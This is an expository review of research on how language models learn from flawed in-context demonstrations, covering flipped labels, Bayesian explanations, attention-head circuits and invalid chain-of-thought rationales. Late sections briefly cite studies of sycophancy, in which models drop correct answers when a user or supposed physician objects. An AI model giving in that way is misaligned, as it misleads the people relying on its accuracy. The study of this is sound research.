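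In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones. They tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, and used two ways of extracting an answer from each. Random labels lowered most models' performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Even when every label was wrong, the demonstrations usually kept most of their advantage over no demonstrations. The main exception was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its classification performance fell by nearly 10% with all-wrong labels, but it still did better than with no demonstrations.

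Other changes hurt performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most setups. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predicted the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format.

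This result is consistent with the Bayesian account, although it is often taken to mean that models don't learn from the pairing of texts and labels. Random labels, like unrelated slips, support no alternative rule. They still show that the task is to sort reviews into positive and negative, which may be all a model needs if it can already judge reviews.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) disputes *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, arguing that the earlier paper's averages hid large differences between tasks and that its results depended on the method. The 2022 paper uses 17 datasets and fits a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. On average, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, so corrupting half the labels would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The slope varied from slightly below zero to 0.815. On one hate-speech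 dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels.

Wrong labels reduced accuracy the least on tasks that the models could hardly do even with correct labels. A model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose, so some of the apparent robustness to wrong labels came from the models' inability to do the task.

### Flipped labels

The experiments with all-wrong labels also mixed up random and systematic errors. Random labels follow no rule, but if a task has only two labels and every demonstration is wrong, the errors are systematic because each label has been swapped for the other. The Bayesian account predicts that a model will adopt the swap once it has seen enough examples to overcome the labels' ordinary meanings.

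Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested this by flipping a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per label. They still scored answers by the true labels, so a model that ignored the flipping would keep its accuracy, while one that followed it would fall well below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all flipped. Small models changed little. The original GPT-3 models, even the largest, fell only to chance, so the examples disrupted their usual answers without teaching them the opposite rule.

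Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at overriding the meanings they learned in pretraining. When the labels had no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", larger models also learned the pairing of inputs and labels better. A theoretical paper, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), argues that small models rely on the most important hidden features, while large models also use less important ones and so are more easily distracted by noise. Under both explanations, bad demonstrations can harm a larger model more than a smaller one.

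Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, also had an effect apart from size, making Google's PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels. Accuracy fell as low as 31% in the untuned models but never clearly below chance in the tuned versions. In Bayesian terms, the extra training seems to have strengthened the prior for the labels' ordinary meanings.

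These models are now old, but later tests on small open-weight models show a similar pattern. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. With eight correct demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of the reviews in a standard sentiment test correctly. With eight flipped ones, it classified 47.4% correctly and gave the flipped label for the other 52.6%, so it had in effect stopped distinguishing good reviews from bad ones.

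Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts with a few examples cannot override the meanings of labels in models of this size, and supports this with a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both. The accuracy figures do support the conclusion for eight examples. They don't show that more examples would fail, and the loss of accuracy was still growing as flipped examples were added. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Bigelow and colleagues tested the same model with many more examples and, on a task with permuted sentiment labels, found much the same sudden switching as with the personas.

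Examples with wrong labels can also help. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, Krishna Kumar measured an accuracy of 40.6% with no examples, 71.6% with examples whose labels were flipped, and 78.4% with correctly labeled ones. The flipped examples therefore raised accuracy by 31 points compared with no examples, though it was about 7 points lower than with correct ones. The model apparently learned something useful about the task from the examples while mostly disregarding their labels.

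Models that aren't transformers also tend to adopt a consistent error. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports a flipped-label test on transformers, state-space models (which compress earlier text into a running summary), and hybrids of the two. On tasks that depend on understanding the given text, all of them picked up the flipped labels to some extent, and the transformers improved most with more examples.

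### Signs of a careless author

Three unrelated slips don't support any particular wrong rule, but they suggest that their author makes mistakes. A model that predicts how a text continues might therefore predict more mistakes of any kind.

A second invented calculation shows how inferring that an author is careless differs from learning a rule. Suppose that careful programmers leave a bug in 1 function out of 100, careless ones leave a bug in 30 out of 100, and there are ten careful programmers for every careless one. Each buggy function multiplies the odds that the author is careless by 30. After two buggy functions, those odds rise from 1:10 to 90:1, and the chance of a bug in the next function rises from about 4% to about 30%. The two bugs need not have anything in common, and the next one may be different again. Counting repeated errors would therefore not detect this effect, although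 accuracy would fall.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub. The researchers gave Codex programming tasks after examples that contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs one time too many. The buggy code usually ran without an error message but returned a wrong result. Codex wrote worse code after these examples than after good ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

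The same model wrote better code when the examples were good, so lack of ability can't explain the gap. The researchers' explanation is that Codex learned to continue code in the style of its training data, where confused code tends to follow confused code. On this view, a more capable model produces more bugs after flawed examples because it is better at recognising a bad programmer and predicting what that programmer would write.

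The researchers considered another explanation, that the model did worse because the buggy prompts were so unusual. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. Their argument is reasonable but untested. The widening gap also slightly favours their own explanation, because one might expect larger models to cope better with unusual input.

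Later work confirms that completions are buggier when the surrounding code has bugs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the model's inference about the author. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) altered an operator in unfinished programs and asked models to complete them. One such change cut the pass rate of CodeGen-2B-mono, an open model for writing code, by more than 50%. However, the altered line was part of the program being tested, so a completion could fail only because it didn't repair or work around that line. In the Codex experiment, the model could have ignored the bugs because they were in the examples.

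Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, found that models completing bug-prone code were about as likely to write the buggy version as the correct one, but did much better on normal code. The models may have inferred the error from the surrounding code, but bug-prone code may also be harder for anyone to get right, and the models may have seen the buggy versions in training. An experimenter trying to separate these explanations with a current model would have to keep the task the same and change only the quality of the earlier code, as the Codex researchers did.

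### Objections to the Bayesian account

The proof by Xie and colleagues requires the prompt's concept to be one the model could have learned in pretraining. If a rule's prior odds are zero, no number of examples can raise them, because each example only multiplies the odds. This isn't a problem for the dropped carry, which is common in schoolwork, but it is harder to see where pretraining data would have included an arbitrary pairing of reviews with "foo" and "bar". Either the model has learned a very broad range of concepts, or it can construct a new rule from the examples, which the proof doesn't cover because it deals only with selecting an existing concept.

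Nobody can observe the prior odds directly. If one model copies a dropped carry after three examples and another never does, a theorist can explain both results by assigning the models different priors. The account is easier to test when it predicts how behaviour should change, for instance that one correct carry should largely cancel the effect of one dropped carry.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a prediction of the Bayesian account that holds for any prior. Their example is a drug trial with results from 50 patients, whose order doesn't matter. A model could predict the next result directly, or first make up results for some more patients and then predict. For a Bayesian reasoner, the two predictions must be equal on average, because invented patients provide no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale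 property. In experiments with simple artificial data, they found violations in models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held for short runs of invented data, but predictions drifted over longer ones.

Falck and colleagues think this falsifies the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. It is evidence against the simple calculation with the dropped carry, in which the order of examples makes no difference. It is weaker evidence against the account of Xie and colleagues, because the artificial text they trained their networks on has an order. Those networks were sensitive to the order of examples and sometimes did better with no examples than with a few.

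*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) describes a simpler experiment, in which prompts listed the results of flipping a biased coin. The models' estimates moved toward the coin's actual bias, as Bayesian inference requires. Three flips were enough to improve the estimates significantly, but even after a hundred they did not fully match the bias.

The most direct challenge comes from *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026). Liu tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gave eight short descriptions of animals, all with the answer "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Every model scored 12% or less. Qwen3-8B scored 86% when the answers were balanced between "cat" and "dog", 42% when seven of the eight were "cat", and 0% when all eight were. The drop from 42% to 0% is compatible with Bayesian inference, because replacing the last "dog" answer removes the only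 evidence against the rule "always answer cat".

Liu's main objection rests on a different test, in which the eight answers were a mix of five meaningless words, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat such varied nonsense as uninformative and rely on what it knows about dogs. Instead, the models gave the five words a combined probability of 42% to 67% and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models retrieve an answer from the words they have seen in the answer position, whether or not those words make sense.

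A Bayesian learner could also produce this result. Eight meaningless answers in a row are good evidence that the ninth will be meaningless, even if they don't show which word it will be. But the result does show that a model doesn't always fall back on common sense when the examples make no sense. Liu's main experiments used models without instruction tuning. Instruction-tuned models behaved similarly with plain text prompts, but the usual chat format reduced the gap between balanced and one-sided answers to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

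## Attention heads that carry the error to the answer

Bayesian inference can explain why a model gives the wrong answer after three dropped carries, but not how the error travels through the network to the answer. Researchers study this by recording the model's internal activity while it reads flawed examples, then removing or replacing parts of the network to see whether the answer changes. In small models that give short answers, a few attention heads can carry much of the error. The same heads also help the model learn unusual rules that are correct, so deleting them is a poor general fix.

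### How heads copy, and how to read a middle layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. In every layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to this list, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's list separately and adds the result. Since only attention heads move information between tokens, an error in a demonstration has to pass through at least one of them to affect the answer.

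Some attention heads work together to continue a repeated sequence. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) illustrates this with the text "a b c a b". First, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds a record of that token, so the position of c also holds the information "preceded by b". In a later layer, an induction head at the final b finds the position with this record and copies its token, c, to the output. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on random sequences. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, experiments that remove induction heads show that they support in-context learning in small models, but the mechanism becomes more complex in larger ones.

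If 47 + 38 = 75 is a failed draft of the problem being solved, these heads could copy 75 into the answer. If it is a demonstration and the problem is 26 + 58, they can't produce 74, which repeats the mistake, by copying, because 74 isn't in the prompt.

The other tool is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. At the end of its computation, a model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this last step early, after some middle layer ℓ:

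scores at layer ℓ = W × normalised residual stream after layer ℓ

The result is the answer the model would give if it skipped the remaining layers. If the lens shows no sensible answer at a layer, the information may still be there in a form that W can't decode.

### False induction heads

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the logit lens to find where in a model wrong demonstrations change its answer. They tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 text-classification datasets. In their permuted-label prompts, every class takes the name of another class. For example, all business stories might be labeled "science" and all science stories "world". With two classes, this is the flipped-label test. The clean baseline is a prompt with correct labels, and they scored answers to both kinds of prompt against the true labels.

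With 40 demonstrations, permuted labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 percentage points, random labels by 15, and prompts with half the labels permuted by 12. Halawi and colleagues also checked that GPT-J was copying the error and not just guessing. On the nine datasets with more than two classes, it chose the label given by the permutation about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as with none.

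Answers read from the early layers with the logit lens were similarly accurate with correct and permuted labels. Accuracy then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to keep rising with correct labels and to fall with permuted ones. With permuted labels, the answer after layer 16 was more accurate than the final answer on all but one dataset. The researchers call this "overthinking", although it happens within the computation of a single token and doesn't involve long chains of thought.

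The middle layers seem to get their accuracy from the ordinary meanings of the labels, so the model may not know the right answer and then override it. When the researchers renamed "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B" in a sentiment test, stopping early no longer gave better-than-chance accuracy. The wording of the prompt also mattered, since accuracy rose and then fell in only 10 of 15 formats for the same test.

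To find out which components cause the fall, the researchers switched off all the attention heads in the late layers and left the MLPs running:

| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, late heads off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

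In GPT-J, removing the late heads recovered about 10 of the 28 points, while removing the late MLPs recovered almost nothing (38.0%). Late heads therefore account for much of the loss in GPT-J. Removing them recovered nothing in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that behave like induction heads but match by category instead of by exact token. In a toy task, a prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then asks about beet. A false induction head attends from beet to the labels that followed the other vegetables, and raises the probability of "sport". The researchers scored each head by how selectively it attends to such labels:

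score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other examples ÷ (number of labels − 1))

Removing the five highest-scoring heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and permuted labels across the 14 datasets. Removing five random heads did little. The researchers chose the heads using only the toy task, so the effect on other datasets is good evidence that these heads have a general role in copying wrong labels.

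Part of the gap closed because accuracy with correct labels fell. That loss averaged only 1.3 points, but it was 6 points on Ethos, a hate-speech dataset. More than half of the average gap remained, perhaps because other heads are involved or because setting a head's output to zero disrupts the model in ways that hide some of the benefit. Removing the same five heads closed 31% of the gap for random labels and 15% for half-permuted labels. The heads can evidently lower accuracy even when the errors follow no rule, perhaps because they copy labels from similar examples whether or not those labels agree.

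### Off-by-one addition

In a classification task, an attention head only has to copy the wrong answer from the prompt, but a model following a wrong arithmetic rule has to compute new numbers. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a simple rule in which every answer is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. Given 3 + 3, a model should answer 7 if it follows the examples and 6 if it ignores them.

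The experiment used six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and numbers up to 999. The answer to the test question never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't copy it. All six learned the rule to some extent and did better with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight examples.

Ye and colleagues traced the computation in Gemma-2 9B, using single-digit sums. Their method, path patching, compares a run on the off-by-one examples with a run on the same sums answered correctly. They take a head's output from the correct run, insert it into the off-by-one run and follow its effect along one route through the network. If the model's preference moves from 7 back towards 6, the head helped to add the extra 1. The method picked out three groups of heads, and the researchers propose that they handle 1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 = in three steps:

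1. **Previous-token heads** record the mismatch. At the first equals sign, the early layers have already worked out 2, but the next token is 3. From the position of the 3, these heads attend back to the equals sign and register the difference. They do the same at the 5.
2. **Function-induction heads** carry the difference to the new sum. By the last equals sign, the early layers have worked out 6. These heads attend to the 3 and the 5, retrieve the recorded difference and write "+1" into the residual stream.
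3. **Consolidation heads**, in the last two layers, attend mainly to the current token and seem to combine the evidence for 6 and 7. Their role is the least clear. In a separate test, their combined effect favoured the ordinary answer.

The first two steps have the same structure as ordinary induction, but they carry a function from the examples to the answer instead of a token. Each head writes only part of the function. One raises the score of the number above the ordinary answer, another raises the scores of all larger digits, and others lower the score of the ordinary answer or the number below it. When the researchers added the outputs of nine such heads to an unrelated prompt, "2=2, 3=", the outputs together pushed the answer from 3 towards 4.

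With 16 examples, Gemma-2 gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function-induction heads with those from the correct run, the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Setting the six heads to zero, or to their average output on ordinary addition, had the same effect, while replacing six random heads made little difference. So the model could still add without these heads, but it needed them to follow the wrong examples.

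The three groups of heads produce most of the effect, but not all of it. Ye and colleagues measured the score of the ordinary answer minus that of the off-by-one answer. The difference was 7.17 with correct examples and −1.26 with off-by-one examples. When they knocked out every attention head outside the three groups, the difference with off-by-one examples was 0.56. That is 78% of the way from 7.17 to −1.26, but the ordinary answer still scored slightly higher.

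Incomplete circuits can be especially misleading about errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that a published circuit matched its model on 99.3% of the examples the model answered correctly, but reproduced only 14.2% of the model's errors. Adding 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit raised that to 75.1%. This problem is less likely to affect Ye and colleagues' circuit because they traced the off-by-one answers directly, but it may still miss heads that matter for other wrong rules.

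They did not test the dropped carry, but their results suggest how a model might imitate it. In 47 + 38 = 75, 26 + 58 = 74 and 19 + 64 = 73, every answer is ten too low. A model could therefore learn "subtract ten" and answer 52 to 35 + 27 without representing the carry. Gemma-2 did well with rules that added or subtracted ten, possibly because it handles numbers digit by digit. A sum without a carry would show which rule the model had learned. For 42 + 36, a model that drops carries should answer 78, which is correct, while one that subtracts ten should answer 68.

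### What else the same heads do

If six heads make a model follow wrong examples, deleting them could protect it. Ye and colleagues point out that this could also damage useful abilities, because the mechanism works the same way whether the rule is right or wrong. They tested the six heads on other tasks where the model has to adjust its usual answer. In one, the answer to a multiple-choice question shifts forward by one letter, such as from A to B. In another, a cipher replaces each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet.

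Accuracy with the six heads removed was 12% on the shifted multiple-choice questions and 36% on the cipher. Removing three more heads with weaker effects brought both to zero or nearly zero. The model could no longer follow these instructions from examples, though a user who writes such a prompt presumably wants it to.

Base-8 addition makes the conflict clearer, because it is ordinary mathematics that looks like an error. Digits in base 8 run from 0 to 7, so a carry happens at eight instead of ten. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41, and 13 + 35 is 50 instead of 48, so the model can get both answers by adding 2 to the base-10 sum. If there is no carry, as in 60 + 16 = 76, both bases give the same answer. With the six heads removed, Gemma-2 did not add the 2 in any of the 300 prompts that the researchers examined.

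In practice the loss would have been small here, because the full model was already poor at base 8. The full model made the right adjustment in only 16% of sums like 13 + 35 and 14% of sums like 25 + 16, and it changed 7% of the answers that needed no adjustment. It had apparently learned something like "add 2" but not when to apply it. This is a reason to doubt that a small model would learn the exact rule for dropping a carry, which also applies only to some sums.

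In the GPT-J experiment, deleting the heads caused only small losses when the labels were correct, but this doesn't answer the objection. A model given correctly labelled reviews can mostly rely on what "positive" and "negative" normally mean, so it hardly needs heads that learn a new pairing. To measure how much deleting the heads hurts performance, an experimenter needs demonstrations that are unusual but correct, such as arithmetic in base 8.

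Other studies have found larger drops in performance. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing all induction heads from three models that had to learn patterns in artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

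Function-vector heads are also involved. They carry a compact representation of the task from the examples to the new question, and Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that in-context learning depends mainly on them. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered few-shot performance. The function-induction heads seem to do a similar job to function-vector heads, but Ye and colleagues found no overlap between the two sets in Llama-2 7B.

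Deleting heads that carry information to the answer can also fail because other heads may carry the same information. *When Context Changes* (2026) tests whether Pythia-160M, a very small model, uses the current value of something after the prompt has changed it. Replacing the outputs of 12 of its 144 heads reproduced 81% of the effect of replacing the outputs of all 144. But removing the heads that favoured the current value had no more effect than removing random heads.

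Milder interventions don't remove the heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examines models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Certain heads attend more to the objection just before the second answer, and shifting their activity in a chosen direction made the models give in less often. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) uses further training to reduce an attention pattern that it links to models imitating their own earlier replies. Overall attention to those replies hardly changes. A method that makes a model follow its context less could still hurt its performance when the context is right.

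### From one token to a long chain of thought

The experiments on permuted labels and off-by-one addition measure a single short answer. A model that writes a long chain of thought can attend to the flawed example again at every token, so the error can enter the reasoning at many points, but the model can also correct it along the way. Because the demonstrations had no rationales, the experiments also can't show which heads carry a false reasoning step.

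The models are also small by current standards. Larger models can learn false arithmetic from examples too. In *MatheMagic* (2025), GPT-5 got steadily better at applying altered arithmetic rules until it had seen about 32 examples. Because GPT-5's weights aren't public, outside researchers can't check whether it uses similar heads.

Some evidence suggests that the late change of answer is not universal. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) applies the logit lens to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters after a supposed physician suggests a wrong answer. The wrong answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares models of different sizes when a user states a wrong opinion. In models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, the signal for the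 correct answer peaked before the final layer and then weakened, much as in GPT-J. In Llama-3.1-70B, it kept growing through the final layer. The comparison included only one large model, so it isn't clear that size made the difference.

Two newer studies do follow errors through longer reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on tasks such as long multiplication and puzzles with up to 50 steps. Most errors occurred at a few kinds of token. In the 50-step version of one puzzle, for example, 78.6% of errors came from recalling the wrong name. At such points in that puzzle, the late heads that write the answer in Qwen2.5-7B carried both the wrong token and the correct one. In two of these heads, the wrong token had an average rank of 2.5 and the correct token 4.3.

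The earlier heads that supported the correct token were largely separate from those that supported the wrong one. Switching off any one of four heads that supported the wrong token raised the probability of the correct token by about 0.6 on average. Li and colleagues used this finding to develop a remedy. Only when the model is uncertain about its next token, a small trained model picks heads to switch off from a list of eight to ten. Across seven tasks, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.7% to 48.5%. When the researchers supplied the exact locations of the errors, accuracy reached 61.3%. The stronger Qwen3-8B improved only from 80.5% to 82.1%.

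Because the heads stay on for most tokens, this approach should do less harm to useful learning than deleting them permanently. But the errors came from the models, not from flawed examples. After many consistent demonstrations, a model might copy a wrong step with high confidence, and then a remedy triggered by uncertainty would never switch on.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, looked for wrong plus or minus signs in otherwise sound calculations by larger models (14 to 72 billion parameters). Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, got 323 instead of 83 because it wrote one minus where it needed a plus. In each model and task, the preference for the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers in at least 70% of the clear cases. MLPs produced most of this preference, and switching off individual attention heads had little effect.

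That seems to contradict the GPT-J results, where late heads caused the harm and late MLPs caused almost none. The results may differ because the errors had different sources. GPT-J had to retrieve a wrong label from the prompt, which only attention can do, whereas a model can write a wrong sign from a bias it already has. Some of the MLPs in Qwen, for example, pushed towards a minus whichever sign the model was writing.

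Agarwal and colleagues then tried to correct the wrong minus signs by subtracting the "minus" direction from the residual stream at the layers they had identified. This reversed from 4% to 93% of the errors, depending on the model and task. In Phi-4, where the errors were most clearly concentrated in the late layers, it reversed only about 4%, partly because about 15 layers contributed to the sign. In Llama-3.3-70B, it reversed 35% of the wrong minus signs in one task, but also 95% of the correct ones. As with base-8 addition, the components that contributed to the errors also contributed to correct answers.

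Neither study put a flawed example in the prompt, so neither shows how a false step in a rationale or a failed draft reaches a model's own chain of thought. A researcher could test this by path patching with two prompts that differ only in that step. They would replace one head's output at a time at the token where the model repeats the error, then let the model continue, since it might still correct the step later.

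## What the correctness of a demonstration is worth

A demonstration can raise a model's accuracy even when its steps make no sense, though the evidence for this comes mostly from models of 2022. Correct demonstrations can also lower accuracy. The evidence for that is newer and includes reasoning models, which may do worse after reading a long, sound solution to a similar problem. A fall in accuracy after a flawed demonstration may therefore have little to do with the flaw.

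### Nonsense that still helps

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Boshi Wang and colleagues (2022) rewrote every rationale in a few-shot prompt so that it no longer logically led to the answer. In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to find that 39 are left. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to find that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6 to get 39. The final answer is still correct, but the 6 has no basis in the problem or the earlier steps.

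The main model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002. On 800 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, it scored 15.4% after demonstrations with answers only, 48.5% after correct rationales and 39.5% after invalid ones. Correct rationales therefore added 33.1 points to the answer-only score, and invalid ones added 24.1, or about 73% as much. On Bamboogle, a set of factual questions that take two steps to answer, invalid rationales kept about 76% of the gain. The paper's best-known claim, that invalid reasoning keeps 80 to 90% of the performance, compares total scores (39.5 is 81% of 48.5), which include what the model could solve without rationales.

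The model didn't imitate the invalid reasoning in its examples, and when it got the right answer, its own steps were almost always valid. Correct rationales still helped, though much less than one might expect. On 196 of the GSM8K problems, only one of the two prompts produced the right answer. It was the prompt with correct rationales 134 times and the one with invalid rationales 62 times. Chance would almost never produce a split that uneven, so the counts are evidence of a systematic difference between the prompts, which Boshi Wang and colleagues conclude is unlikely.

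To find out what else the rationales contributed, the researchers went back to the correct ones and disturbed either their order or their relevance to the question. They did this separately for the numbers and the wording:

| Change to the correct rationale | What happens to Leah's chocolates | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5% |
| Numbers out of order | Leah starts with 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates | 35.8% |
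| Wording out of order | The sisters eat before the text says what they had | 25.8% |
| Both out of order | Both of these faults | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant wording | The same sums, but about the length of Patricia's hair | 32.8% |
| Irrelevant numbers | 19 + 31 = 50, then 50 − 29 = 21 | 27.5% |
| Both irrelevant | Patricia's hair, with 19, 31 and 29 | 11.0% |

Completely irrelevant rationales did more harm than leaving the rationales out. In 15 of 20 outputs that the researchers read, the model also wrote a rationale unrelated to its question, often about cats and dogs or passengers on buses. It had not copied the errors in the invalid rationales. This difference fits the Bayesian account, because those errors vary, while the irrelevant rationales all have the same fault.

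The relevance test is also flawed, because new numbers change the final answer, from 39 to 21 in Leah's case, so some of that loss may come from wrong answers. Irrelevant wording left the answer correct but still lowered the score by almost 16 points.

Boshi Wang and colleagues think the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the demonstrations mainly showed it what form its output should take. The results for Flan-PaLM support this. Google had trained that model on worked solutions to both kinds of task, and none of the changes to the demonstrations affected its performance significantly.

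### Harder tasks and longer prompts

Critics objected that these results came from a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore used BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They gave Codex three demonstrations per task. In one, the problem is to evaluate "not ((not not True))", which is False. The invalid rationale reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. It then repeats the mistake, and the two errors cancel out, so the final answer is still correct.

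Averaged over all the tasks, correct rationales did best, invalid ones did slightly worse, and both did better than answers alone. Schaeffer and colleagues overstate the flaws when they call the invalid reasoning completely illogical. The Boolean rationale, for example, still begins with a correct statement of the order of operations. They also tested only one model, and the results varied widely between tasks.

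Researchers preparing their own prompts found that at least three of the published rationales for these tasks already contained errors. One replaced −41 with −61 for no reason and then gave (−61) × (−3) as 123. The product is 183, but 123 was the right answer to the original problem. The creators of the prompts confirmed the mistakes. Earlier measurements of the benefits of "correct" demonstrations had therefore included some incorrect ones.

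Both experiments used answer-only demonstrations as the baseline. These lead the model to answer at once, whereas even an invalid rationale gets it to write out steps. Much of the apparent benefit of invalid rationales may therefore come from writing steps at all. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step", with no demonstrations, is a better baseline for testing this. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Hao Yang, Zhiyu Yang and colleagues, 2025) included it and found that demonstrations from other tasks, such as questions about sports, sometimes did significantly better than the instruction on GSM8K and nearly as well as mathematical demonstrations. So a rationale has to suit the question it accompanies, but that question needn't resemble the one the model must solve.

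The same study shows that a few invalid rationales may be harmless only because they are few. The researchers swapped the arithmetic operators in GSM8K rationales, which would turn 5 + 6 = 11 into 5 − 6 = 11, and moved the dates in date problems by 30 days, but left the final answers correct. Accuracy hardly changed with four or five demonstrations but fell by about half on both tasks with 40. These errors follow a fixed rule, unlike the invented steps about Leah's chocolates, and 40 examples are much stronger evidence for a rule than four.

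Text-davinci-002 and Codex are now several generations old, and few people would use three demonstrations to get a current model to write out its steps. But *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports a similar finding for fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned only on solutions with wrong final answers got most of the improvement that models fine-tuned on correct solutions did, though many of the incorrect solutions may have been sound until a late mistake.

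### Correct demonstrations that mislead

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, distinguish between the correctness of a demonstration and its utility:

correctness: the answer shown = the right answer to the question shown

utility = error rate without the demonstration − error rate with it

Whether a demonstration is correct depends only on its content, but its utility also depends on the model, the other demonstrations and the test questions. If a model gets 20% of test questions wrong without a demonstration and 23% wrong with it, the demonstration has a utility of −3 percentage points, even if it is correct.

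To produce such cases, the researchers edited the questions in demonstrations and kept the answers right. In a sentiment test, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive. They changed "can" to "can't" and the label to "negative". Each prompt had 32 demonstrations, and the researchers tested it both on ordinary reviews and on reviews edited in the same way:

| Model | Test reviews | No demonstrations | 32 ordinary demonstrations | 32 edited demonstrations |
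|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Edited | 93.6% | 48.0% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Edited | 79.1% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Ordinary | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Edited | 84.5% | 46.1% | 93.9% |

All of these demonstrations are correct, yet Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell almost to chance when it was given edited demonstrations and tested on ordinary reviews, or the other way around. Larger models did better with edited demonstrations. With 32 edited demonstrations, Gemma-4-31B still classified 99.9% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 83.2% for the 2B version.

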